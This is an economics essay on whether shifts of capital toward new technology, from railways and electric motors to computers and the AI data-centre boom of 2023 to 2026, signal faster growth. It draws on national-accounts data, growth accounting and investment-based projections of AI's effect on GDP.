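Neither railways nor electricity produced explosive growth, so they can't directly test whether explosive growth requires a shift of capital. American manufacturing in the 1920s comes closest to a test. Its productivity growth rose from under 1% a year to over 5%, while its total capital barely grew and the equipment behind the change was a small part of costs. This makes it more plausible that a big acceleration could come from reorganising work around a fairly cheap technology, with only a small change in the value of different kinds of capital. But 5% a year in one sector for ten years is still far from 20% a year in a whole economy, and factories could switch to unit drive only once.

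The timing gives some support to treating a shift of capital as an early sign of faster growth. Railway building peaked in the late 1840s, and railways added most to growth between 1850 and 1870. Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, and productivity rose rapidly in the 1920s. Someone who saw the railway figures in 1847 would have been right to expect a larger effect on growth later, but that effect was only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

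Track and stations last for decades, so railways could keep earning a rising share of national income after 1870 even though their capital per worker had almost stopped growing. But most computers lose their value within a few years. If AI's benefits also depend on firms reorganizing their work, firms may have to replace their computers several times before the benefits arrive.

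## Computers in the capital stock, 1960 to 2022

American businesses began buying computers in quantity around 1960, and for the next 50 years computers got cheaper much faster than steam or electric power ever had. This makes them the closest precedent for AI hardware. If falling prices were enough to raise a technology's share of capital, computers should make up a large part of it by now.

### Falling or steady, depending on the denominator

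Nordhaus calculated information capital's share of all private fixed assets, including housing. The share of information processing equipment rose from 1.8% in 1960 to 4.5% in 1990, then fell to 3.7% in 2012. Software's share rose from almost nothing to 1.6%.

The drop in the hardware share, which he called surprising, largely reflects a decline in business equipment of all kinds. In his table, such equipment fell from 19.0% to 15.5% of private assets between 1990 and 2012. The Stanford group instead measures hardware as a share of equipment alone, and that share more than doubled by 1990 and then held steady.

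| Share of capital | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment, of all private fixed assets | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Information processing equipment, of business equipment | 10% | 24% | 24% |
| Computers and peripherals, of all private fixed assets | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Computers and peripherals, of business equipment | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| Software, of all private fixed assets | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
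| Information processing equipment plus software, of all private fixed assets | 1.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Hardware's share of the capital stock fell after 1990, but software's share rose by almost exactly the same amount. Information capital's share therefore held nearly steady if software is included.

Equipment is the better denominator here because the value of all private assets depends heavily on building prices. According to BEA's totals, private assets other than business equipment and intellectual property rose in value by 31% from the end of 2020 to the end of 2022. Nearly all of these assets are buildings and other structures, and a country can't expand its buildings by nearly a third in two years, so most of the rise must have come from higher prices. Those higher prices lowered computing's share of all assets even where firms kept buying as many computers as before.

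By 2022, business equipment had fallen further, to 13.0% of private fixed assets. If information processing equipment still made up 24% of business equipment that year, it was only 3.1% of all private assets. BEA's figures for intellectual property, which includes software and R&D, rose from 6.4% of private assets in Nordhaus's table for 2012 to 7.0% in 2022.

Firms' purchases allow a rough estimate for computers alone. In 2012 the stock was worth about $183 billion, or 1.8 times that year's purchases. If the ratio was the same in 2022, the stock was then worth about $280 billion, which is 0.4% of private fixed assets and 3.3% of business equipment. Because Nordhaus rounded his figures, the share of equipment could be anywhere from 3.0% to 3.6%. Any share in that range is about the same as in 2012.

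Computers also make up only a small part of the hardware share. In 1960, when computers were too few to register, information processing equipment was already a tenth of business equipment. Its share rose by 2.7 percentage points by 1990 in Nordhaus's table, and computers account for only 0.7 of those points. The rest was telephone equipment, instruments and office machines. Some of that was computing in another form, since digital telephone switches use much the same technology as computers, but a lot of it wasn't.

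### Sixteen years of flat spending

In the third quarter of 2000, near the end of the dot-com boom, American businesses were buying computers and peripherals at a rate of $106 billion a year, according to BEA. By the end of 2002 the rate had dropped to $77 billion. In early 2017 it was about $100 billion, still below the 2000 peak even before adjusting for inflation.

The amount of computing this money bought rose enormously. The table combines the spending figures with the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* and *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*, which both adjust for the quality of the machines. The last row compares each year's spending with the value of all business equipment in use.

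| Computers and peripherals | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billions of dollars | 12.5 | 38.6 | 103.2 | 103.5 | 160.3 |
| Price (2017 = 100) | 8,403 | 2,222 | 317 | 102 | 101 |
| Quantity bought (2017 = 100) | 0.14 | 1.6 | 31 | 96 | 149 |
| Spending per $100 of business equipment | $0.91 | $1.59 | $2.71 | $1.82 | $1.86 |

From 2000 to 2012, the price of computers fell by 9% a year and the quantity rose by 10% a year, so firms spent almost the same amount in 2012 as in 2000. Falling prices account arithmetically for the whole gap between spending and quantity, but they don't explain why firms didn't respond to cheaper machines by buying even more, as they had in the 1990s.

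After 2012 the official price of computers hardly moved, and firms bought slightly less computing in 2016 than in 2012. The statistics may have missed some of the improvement. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, presented evidence that the official price index for microprocessors had substantially understated how fast they were getting cheaper. If the computer index had a similar error, firms got more computing than the table shows, but their spending on it was still flat.

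Some of the money went into software. Firms invested $14 million in it in 1959, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products by Type*. In 1998 they invested $123 billion in software and about $88 billion in computers. By 2022 software investment had reached about $606 billion, nearly four times what firms spent on computers. The 2022 software figure is the total from DBnomics' *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* minus BEA's figure for the equipment.

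Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, suggested that computers and software might be complements, so that a firm with cheaper computers buys more software to run on them. From 1990 to 1998, the price of hardware fell by 19.5% a year and that of software by only 1.7%. When only one of two complements gets much cheaper, the other tends to take a growing share of spending, which is how Baumol explained the rising cost of the performing arts. The 1.7% figure may understate the fall in software prices, because the official price index for nearly two thirds of software investment assumed that programmers never became more productive.

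Rented computing is a weaker explanation than it seems, because a cloud provider's servers still count in the national total if they are in the United States. Renting lowers the total only if shared machines stand idle less often, so fewer are needed. This probably happened, just as one motor driving ten machines needed less capacity than ten separate motors. But cloud computing was too small before about 2008 to explain why spending stagnated from 2000 on.

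Production abroad also can't explain much of it, at least directly, because imported computers count as American investment too. Foreign factories may have lowered the price of computers, but the price index already includes that effect. Production abroad matters more for growth, because part of what computers added to the American economy in the 1990s came from manufacturing them.

### What the 1990s boom did for growth

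In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By then businesses had been buying computers for more than 20 years, but output per hour was growing more slowly than in the 1960s.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 1994 that computers were too small a part of the capital stock to have contributed much to growth, so there was no puzzle. They repeated the exercise in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) and found that this was no longer true. They used the same kind of growth accounting that Crafts later applied to steam.

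| US nonfarm business, yearly averages | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Growth of computer hardware in use | 31% | 17% | 36% |
| Hardware's share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Points of growth from hardware | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Points of growth from software and communications equipment | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.7% |

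The stock of computer hardware in use grew by 31% a year for 17 years but added only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual economic growth, because its share of income was 1%. British railways followed much the same pattern in the 1830s and 1840s, growing quickly but adding little to economic growth.

The income shares come from the user cost. For a personal computer in 1997, Oliner and Sichel added a 4% return, 30% for depreciation and 34% for the fall in its price, so each $100 worth of PCs had to earn $68 a year. They also measured the stock by what the machines could do rather than what they would sell for. In their example, a firm has one new PC and two three-year-old ones, each half as powerful as the new one and due to be scrapped after its fourth year. Together the three can do the work of two new PCs, but they would sell for only as much as one and a quarter, because the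 old ones have just a year left.

Jorgenson and Stiroh estimate that in 1998, computers, software and communications equipment made up 3.4% of US tangible capital, counting land and household durables, but provided 11.2% of capital services. Computer hardware alone provided nearly 3.5% of those services. Assets that make up only a few per cent of the capital stock can therefore have a noticeable effect on growth.

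Growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attribute almost half a point of this increase to firms using more information technology and another quarter of a point to greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them. Together, these account for about two thirds of the increase.

Jorgenson and Stiroh reached similar results with a broader definition of output that includes the services of housing and household goods. They estimated that business computers contributed 0.46 percentage points a year to growth in 1995–98, up from 0.19 in 1990–95, while software and communications equipment added another 0.30. But they found little evidence that the benefits had spread beyond the firms that made or bought the equipment. Finance and other services used computers heavily but still had slow productivity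 growth. Some of that may be measurement error, since a bank's output is hard to measure.

Some economists thought computers had contributed less. Oliner and Sichel compared their estimate for hardware with those of other economists, which ranged from plus 0.82 to minus 0.27 points a year. The negative estimate, by Michael Kiley, assumes that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work, and that during a boom this disruption reduces output by more than the existing machines add. Oliner and Sichel thought this overstated the disruption, because computer systems need a lot of upkeep even when nobody is replacing them. Robert Gordon attributed much of the acceleration to the business cycle and at first attributed none of the rest to the use of computers. With revised data, he found that other causes, possibly including the use of computers, could explain some of it. *Information Technology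 and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, nevertheless described an emerging consensus that both making and using information technology had contributed substantially.

The productivity surge lasted until about 2004, well after the slump in computer purchases had begun. This fits the experience of the electrified factories, where firms kept finding better ways to work after they had installed the motors. Byrne and colleagues found that information technology still contributed significantly to productivity growth after 2004, but less than it had between 1995 and 2004.

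The American technology think tank ITIF (2016) cites a higher estimate by David Byrne and Carol Corrado of 1.4 points a year from 2004 to 2014. Since economy-wide productivity grew by about half a percent a year from 2010 to 2015, this estimate would mean that everything else combined reduced productivity. *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on Byrne and colleagues' paper, notes that productivity growth slowed similarly during electrification before picking up again. By 2022, there had been no second acceleration on the scale of the 1920s.

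### What 50 years of falling prices did to the share

From 1960 to 2010 the official price of computers fell by 16% a year, to less than a five-thousandth of its starting level. In 1985 firms spent $1.82 on computers for every $100 of business equipment they had, and in 2022 they spent $1.86. Computers' share grew quickly while they were spreading to new users, but after that a further 97% drop in price made little lasting difference to it.

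Data from the 1990s alone could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. If we treat the last row of the spending table as computers' share, the share-change rule from Nordhaus's model gives an elasticity of substitution of about 1.27 for 1990 to 2000, almost the same as the 1.25 in his simulation. The rule gives about 0.65 for the next 12 years. For the whole period from 1990 to 2012, it gives 1.04, which is so close to one that the share had no clear trend.

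This calculation is crude because it attributes every change in spending to the price of computers. The internet arrived in those years and gave firms other reasons to buy computers, so the response to price alone was probably weaker than 1.04, which would agree with the low estimates from Bontadini and colleagues. Income shares followed a similar path. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, computers earned a larger share of business income in the dot-com boom than they do now.

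AI might be different because it could work without a person operating it. Most office computers need a user, like the pilot in Nordhaus's aircraft example, so the number of people limits the number of machines. Once every accountant in a firm has a PC, a lower price is a reason to buy a better PC or to pay less for the same one, but rarely to buy each accountant a second. If an AI system could do the accounts by itself, the firm could run as many copies as it had profitable work for.

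But many older computers also worked unattended. Banks had machines processing payments overnight long before 2000, and servers delivered web pages on request. These computers took over a good deal of clerical work, yet computers' share of equipment still stopped rising. AI would have to take over a much wider range of work, and keep taking on more as the price of computing fell. Otherwise a rise in computing's share could end as the one in the 1990s did, with firms buying far more computing for about the same money.

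## The rise in computing investment since 2023

American firms' spending on computers rose slowly after 2017 and then dipped. In the third quarter of 2023, they were buying computers and peripherals at an annual rate of $146 billion, 11% less than a year earlier. By the second quarter of 2026 the rate was $406 billion, according to BEA, after growing about 45% a year. In the 1990s, it took the whole decade for spending to multiply by as much.

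| Quarter | Spending on computers, yearly rate | Approximate share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2000 | $106bn | 1.0% |
| Q3 2023 | $146bn | 0.5% |
| Q3 2024 | $188bn | 0.6% |
| Q3 2025 | $281bn | 0.9% |
| Q2 2026 | $406bn | 1.3% |

The closest precedent is the arrival of the personal computer. Spending rose from $11 billion a year at the start of 1980 to $36 billion at the end of 1984, then hardly changed for two years.

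Investment in information processing equipment rose again in the third quarter of 2026, growing at a yearly rate of 37.4% after inflation, according to advance figures reported in Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Inside the Suits' *Said equipment investment hit a record, growing 16.6% a year*, which used the same official tables, found that information processing equipment accounted for $214 billion of the $297 billion rise in all equipment investment between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Real spending on computers alone grew by 38% a year. At unchanged prices, this would put the third-quarter rate of computer spending at about $414 billion, but prices also rose, so the actual figure was probably nearer $450 billion.

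If so, computers supplied only a little over half of the $214 billion, and other information processing equipment, such as networking gear, must have grown as well. That would be a departure from 2025, when firms' spending on that other equipment was nearly flat, moving from a rate of $362 billion in the first quarter to $359 billion in the last, according to BEA. Revisions between releases make the comparison rough.

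Investment started from a much higher level and rose more slowly when software is included. According to the BEA, spending on information processing equipment and software rose 19%, from $1,311 billion a year in early 2025 to $1,562 billion in early 2026. Computers accounted for $161 billion of the $251 billion increase, although they had made up only a sixth of the total in early 2025.

Computing's share of investment has risen partly because other investment has weakened, and it would have risen somewhat even if firms had bought no more computers than before. Business investment outside computers and software fell year over year in each of the six quarters up to the first quarter of 2026, according to Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*. Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) argues that AI is taking real resources away from other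 projects, and mentions reports that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers. High interest rates may also explain some of the weakness.

The spending is large enough to change the capital stock within a couple of years. If the computers in use were worth about $280 billion at the end of 2022 and computers lose 40% of their value a year, purchases since then would have raised the stock to about $490 billion by mid-2026. That would be roughly 5% of business equipment, up from 3.3% in 2022. The stock would be worth more if scarce chips have kept up the value of older machines.

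The rise in computing investment has not come with unusual economic growth so far. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The rate was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Growth over the four quarters ending in the third quarter of 2026 was a little above 2%.

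### Separating AI from ordinary computers

The national accounts record AI servers and office PCs in the same category. To separate AI spending from the rest, Epoch AI estimated what firms would have spent on computers without the AI boom. In June 2026 it put AI infrastructure at about 0.8% of US GDP and total computing infrastructure at about 1.5%, up from 0.7% earlier.

The method extends the 2015–2022 trend in computers' share of GDP to the present and attributes any spending above it to AI. The share was about 0.55% in 2015 and 0.62% in 2022. The trend gives about 0.67% for early 2026, but the actual share was about 1.2%, so the method attributes spending equal to a little over half a percent of GDP to AI.

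Epoch AI then adds the Census Bureau's figures for data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking gear. It makes its own estimate because the official category for communications equipment combines data-centre switches with telephone equipment. The estimate is based on the sales of Arista, which makes network switches. In the third quarter of 2025, Arista had 19% of the world market for data-centre switches of the common Ethernet type, and its sales implied a world market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of this equipment, or $25 billion, goes to the United States, and adds an estimate for a different kind of switch that Nvidia sells.

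The table gives a rough breakdown. The two totals are Epoch AI's, while the components are approximations from the same kinds of data.

| | Share of US GDP, early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Servers and other computers above trend | 0.55% |
| Data-centre buildings | 0.15% |
| Networking gear | 0.1% |
| **AI infrastructure** | **0.8%** |
| Computers on trend | 0.7% |
| **All computing infrastructure** | **1.5%** |

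The AI figure depends on the trend assumed for ordinary computer spending. If the ordinary share had stayed at its 2015–2022 average, the AI part would be about 0.1 points higher. Epoch AI mentions that firms may also have put off buying office computers to pay for AI, which would make the AI part higher too. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may get less reliable further from the pre-boom years, because other things also change how many computers firms buy. For now the estimate has some independent support, because spending on computers since mid-2023 has closely followed both net imports of AI processors and Nvidia's sales to American customers. The total, which has doubled to 1.5%, doesn't depend on the trend.

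### The dot-com and telecoms boom

Spending on computers passed its dot-com peak as a share of GDP around the end of 2025. In 2000 firms spent $2.71 on computers for every $100 of business equipment they had. In 2025 they spent about $2.90, measured against the stock at the end of 2024, and the rate for the second quarter of 2026 was well over $4.

Total business investment was growing faster during the dot-com boom. *Nonresidential Fixed Investment in the DotCom Boom/Bust* (Chinn 2026) gives a yearly growth rate of 14.4% at the start of 2000. Investment rose at a yearly rate of 10.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.2% in the second, and Wiseman's advance figure for the third is 12.7%. The 1990s boom was broader than the current one, which is mostly in computing. But the 2026 figures are preliminary. Statistics published in 2001 put the growth rate for early 2000 at 19.1%, and later revisions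 lowered it by about a quarter.

During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, companies laid fibre-optic cable, which stays usable for decades, so much of it was still there when demand caught up. Today most of the money goes into servers. If servers lose 40% of their value a year, those bought in a boom are worth about a fifth of their original value after three years. The buildings and power connections last much longer, but they are the smaller part of the cost. A halt in spending would therefore reverse the shift in the capital stock much faster than it did with fibre.

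### Why an imported server adds little to GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians calculate it largely by adding up what people, firms and governments spend. That spending includes goods from abroad, so they subtract imports. This correction doesn't mean that buying a foreign server reduces American output.

Suppose an American cloud company buys a server made in Mexico for $100,000 and pays an American firm $20,000 to deliver and install it. The server arrives in one quarter, is stored in a warehouse, and goes into service the next quarter.

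| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in equipment | 0 | +$120,000 |
| Change in inventories | +$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Imports, subtracted | −$100,000 | 0 |
| **Effect on GDP** | **0** | **+$20,000** |
| Investment minus imports, ignoring inventories | −$100,000 | +$120,000 |

Investment rises by $120,000, but GDP rises by only $20,000, the value of the work done in the United States. The last row shows the result of subtracting computer imports from computer investment without accounting for the computers in the warehouse. By that calculation, the boom seems to lower GDP in one quarter and raise it in the next, although output changed little in either.

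For the whole economy, a category's contribution to growth in a quarter is roughly

contribution = share of GDP × real growth at a yearly rate

At the end of 2024, business spending on computers was about 0.62% of GDP. Firms bought 19.5% more computers in the next quarter, a simple yearly rate of 78%. Multiplying that rate by the share of GDP gives a contribution to GDP growth of 0.48 percentage points, which matches the figure in BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*. This contribution measures purchases of new computers, whereas the growth-accounting contributions for steam and for computers in the 1990s measure what the machines already in use helped to produce.

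Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that investment in technology, including software, added more than a percentage point to growth in the first quarter of 2025 before imports are subtracted, but only about 0.3 points after. Imports of computers rose at a yearly rate of 236% that quarter. Over the first nine months of 2025, the contribution net of imports was about a fifth of all growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year. His figure is compatible with the one-fifth estimate because foreign factories met much of that demand.

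Soto and colleagues also include data centres and power facilities, and try to avoid subtracting laptops that went to households. The trade figures don't record who bought an imported computer, so they subtract only a fraction of computer imports, equal to the share of capital goods in imports of capital and consumer goods combined. *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, from Axios, reports their estimate that the AI buildout contributed 0.75 points in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports and 0.14 after. For the first quarter of 2026, they estimate a contribution of 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for imports. One would expect changes this large between quarters if some machines are imported in one quarter and put into use in another.

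In the third quarter of 2026, AI investment and AI-related imports were about equal, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). By that estimate, buying computers and software directly contributed almost none of the quarter's 4.3% growth.

Comparing whole years smooths out some of this. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculates that technology investment, on the broadest definition, accounted for 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Excluding items such as medical instruments and photocopiers lowers this to 44%, and subtracting net imports lowers it to 36%. Knightley settles on about a third. With growth of 2%, that is around 0.7 percentage points a year, about the same as information technology's contribution from 1974 to 1990, which was calculated by a different method.

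All of these figures may be somewhat low. Carpinelli and colleagues suspect that the statistics miss some of the income from American chip design. A server's price includes payment for chips that Nvidia designed in California. If $50,000 of the Mexican server's price pays for American design, the accounts should record an American export of $50,000, and the purchase would then add $70,000 to GDP instead of $20,000.

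The full $120,000 spent on the server imported from Mexico still enters the American capital stock, so the United States can shift its capital toward computers very quickly while the purchases add little to its growth. A small net contribution to GDP is therefore not evidence that the shift is small. A large gross contribution, meanwhile, would not show whether the machines are useful.

Output from the machines comes later. Carpinelli and colleagues describe a rack of 72 AI chips that costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling. Cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one, and running it costs about $0.2 million. At those prices, a rack that is always busy pays for itself in less than a year. The rent counts toward GDP directly when the computing goes to a final user, such as a household with a chatbot subscription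 or a foreign firm, but not when an American firm uses it to make something else.

Those rents are also far above the user cost. With a 7% required return and a 40% loss of value, $100 worth of computers has to earn $47 a year to break even. The rack earns at least $140 per $100. That estimate assumes list prices and full use, which overstates income because large customers negotiate discounts. Even at half that income, AI hardware would earn well over its user cost, and an income share calculated from user cost would be too low. Returns this high normally attract more supply until they disappear, so they indicate scarcity rather than what computing will earn in the long run.

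### Where the chips are made

Most of the value that the United States subtracts from its GDP as imports counts toward the GDP of other countries. American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Asia, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan and Samsung's in South Korea, make them. Other firms then assemble the chips into servers. The value of American server imports almost doubled from the first nine months of 2024 to the same months of 2025, and Carpinelli and colleagues found that the servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. AI-related products made up 23% of all American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by the economist Michael Waugh cited by Axios.

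The boom should affect growth much more visibly in Taiwan than in the United States. An extra $100 billion of chip sales is about 0.3% of American GDP but more than 10% of Taiwan's. Not all of it would be Taiwanese output, because chip factories use imported machines and materials, but even half would be more than 5% of Taiwan's GDP.

South Korea mainly supplies memory, which has become a bottleneck as AI models grow. Samsung and SK Hynix together make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of working memory, and Soto and colleagues use the Bank of Korea's export prices as a guide to what AI hardware costs. Korean export revenue is a tricky indicator of output because it also rises with prices. If memory prices rise by 50% and factories ship the same number of chips, revenue rises by 50% but real output doesn't change. The country is still richer, because its exports buy more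 imports.

The shift of capital toward computing equipment would be harder to see in Taiwan or South Korea. A chip maker invests in factories, which can cost tens of billions of dollars each, and in the machines inside them. If statisticians in the two countries follow BEA and leave both out of information processing equipment, a Taiwanese version of the Stanford group's hardware share could fall during a computing boom. A better indicator there would be the semiconductor industry's share of all investment, which would include both factories and machines.

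Rapid growth in Taiwan would show that foreign demand for chips is strong, much as an oil exporter grows when the price of oil rises. The Stanford claim is also about a different kind of growth. Whether AI can speed up growth in general depends on what the buyers achieve with the chips, and most of them are outside Taiwan. Asian factory output can reveal the same investment earlier, because chips leave the factory before anyone installs the servers.

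Knightley reports that US construction spending in technology other than data centres has fallen back since the main federal subsidies for chip factories ended.

### Spending, computing power and AI output

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) measures the boom by output rather than spending, and estimates that US production of AI grew by more than 2,000% a year in both 2024 and 2025. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

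One estimate of the yearly value of AI computing in the United States starts with the electricity consumed by AI data centres. It uses the power needs of each type of chip to calculate how many hours the chips ran, then multiplies those hours by the cost of renting such a chip. The estimate includes computing that nobody paid rent for.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI computing | $37bn | $90bn | $219bn |
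| Computing power, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |

The value grew by about 144% a year and computing power by about 213%. Korinek and McKelvey lack data on how companies use their chips, so they assume that half the computing power goes to answering users' requests and half to research and training new models.

They then adjust each half for quality. For users' requests, they track the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token falls by 97% a year, but answers become about 2.2 times as long, so the price of an answer falls by 94%, or about 16-fold. Spending also grows 2.4-fold, so it buys about 39 times as much. For training, computing power roughly triples each year and better algorithms make each unit nearly three times as effective, so output grows almost ninefold. Averaging the two halves gives growth of about 2,300% a year.

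The result for users' requests depends on the price index. With the 38.5% yearly price fall in Bontadini and colleagues' trial index, the same spending figures imply that the amount of AI bought grows about fourfold a year, not 39-fold. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that nobody knows how well benchmark scores correspond to economic value. They calculate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, real GDP would have grown by an extra two percentage points in 2024 and four in 2025. Official figures show no such acceleration. Either most of the gains have not yet reached final output, or the statistics don't capture them. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that mismeasurement is already large enough to matter for headline growth.

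The unadjusted figures are more useful for the question of capital because they use rental values, which come close to measuring what AI hardware earns. Nordhaus's theory is about hardware's share of income. The value of AI computing rose from about 0.13% of GDP in 2023 to 0.7% in 2025. These figures include the cost of electricity and assume that the rent for a given chip stays constant over time. The fivefold rise in two years started from a tiny base, but it is much faster than any rise in the earlier record of computers' income share.

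The boom looks different again in the official price statistics.

| What is being priced | Price change in a year | Growth in spending | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals, official index | +5% | 72% | 65% |
| AI computing power | −23% | 142% | 214% |
| AI answers at a fixed benchmark score | −94% | 142% | about 3,750% |

The first row compares the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, using price data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the growth rate in BEA's *Real gross private domestic investment*. The other two rows cover 2025. By the official measure, computer prices rose after falling almost every year for decades. Baker reports that the price increase reached a yearly rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 and attributes it to demand for chips.

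Changes in price indexes alone can also move measured growth. BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth in 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, and software accounted for much of the revision to investment. The main reason was new data on software prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026).

In Nordhaus's model, computing's share rises because computing gets cheaper and buyers respond strongly. But the official index shows no fall in price since 2023, while the share more than doubled. If the index is right, the cause would have to be new uses for computers, with scarcity also raising spending. If the index misses most of the improvement in AI chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 50% more performance per dollar each year, the rise in computers' share of GDP would fit an elasticity of about 1.8. That figure would still attribute to lower prices any demand that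 came from better AI models. The spending data alone can't separate the two explanations. With strong substitution, the share should keep rising when chips become plentiful and prices fall again. If scarcity and a burst of new uses explain the boom, the share could fall then, as it did after 2000.

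## What firms' investment implies about the growth they expect

A company that buys a server loses money unless the server earns back its cost within a few years. If companies invest sensibly, their spending therefore shows roughly how much they expect to earn, and economists can use it to estimate the growth that would justify the investment. Economists call this a revealed-preference argument. The estimate reflects companies' expectations, which may be wrong, but economists can make it before AI's effects appear in the productivity statistics.

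*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) applies the argument to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most spending on AI infrastructure.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the five firms | $155bn | $150bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |

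Most of the 2026 total comes from the companies' own forecasts. No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's total from leases, customer contracts and recent growth. Goldman Sachs puts AI capital spending in 2026 at a similar $765 billion, but it derived this from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, without estimating demand for AI.

Company accounts do not cover the same spending as the national investment data. The five firms' totals include buildings, data centres abroad and Amazon's warehouses. They leave out xAI and several smaller data-centre companies, which together spent about another $40 billion in 2025.

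### From spending to productivity

The model has two sectors, AI and everything else. In each of them,

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

Firms add capital until the last dollar's worth earns only its user cost. For AI capital, Wachter and Wachter set this cost at 40 cents a year, the sum of a 15% required return and 25% depreciation. Under this rule, if productivity doubles, the amount of capital worth owning also doubles. The capital firms want therefore grows by the same percentage as they believe productivity has grown.

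To measure it, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the firms then owned 155 ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion. If capital grows by a factor m at the start of that period, the money has to replace a quarter of the old stock once, pay for the expansion, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

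2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75 × m)

The solution is m = 2.7. If AI productivity had risen by less than this, the investment would lose money.

The firms add about $1,050 billion of capital, and each dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. Capital receives a third of the sector's output in the formula, so each dollar of capital corresponds to $1.20 of output a year. The added capital therefore corresponds to about $1.25 trillion of output a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. Wachter and Wachter contrast this with Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 5% includes what the extra capital produces.

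The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that capital receives one third of the AI sector's output, which looks low. Data centres employ few people, and by Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, running AI chips costs only a small part of the rent they earn. If capital received two thirds, the same spending would still imply a 2.7-fold rise in productivity, but it would add only about 2.6% to GDP. The calculation also compares worldwide spending with American GDP, which overstates the gain.

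The factor of 2.7 is uncertain. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast or an estimate when the paper came out in June 2026. If spending in 2027 only matched the forecast for 2026, the factor would be 2.4. Wachter and Wachter also try a depreciation rate of 15%, because data-centre buildings last much longer than servers, and this lowers the factor to 2.2. A rate of 40% would raise it to 3.1. They keep 2.7 because they regard it as a real change in productivity that shouldn't depend on depreciation conventions. But they calculated 2.7 with the same equation, so anyone who prefers the lower depreciation rate should also accept the lower factor.

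Firms may also be investing because they hope for a future breakthrough. In the model, an even chance of another productivity jump next year makes firms want 78% more capital immediately. Wachter and Wachter assume that firms didn't consider this possibility before 2028, and acknowledge that their estimate would be lower if firms had. If firms had already seen an even chance of a second jump as large as the first, a past rise of about 1.9 times would justify the same spending.

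### Three scenarios to 2030

Wachter and Wachter call each 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity a boom. They assume a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios. The last column of the table divides their figures for AI capital by all private capital, with non-AI capital held constant.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Added GDP | AI share of output | AI share of capital |
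|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | – | – | – | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% | 6.8% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 16% |

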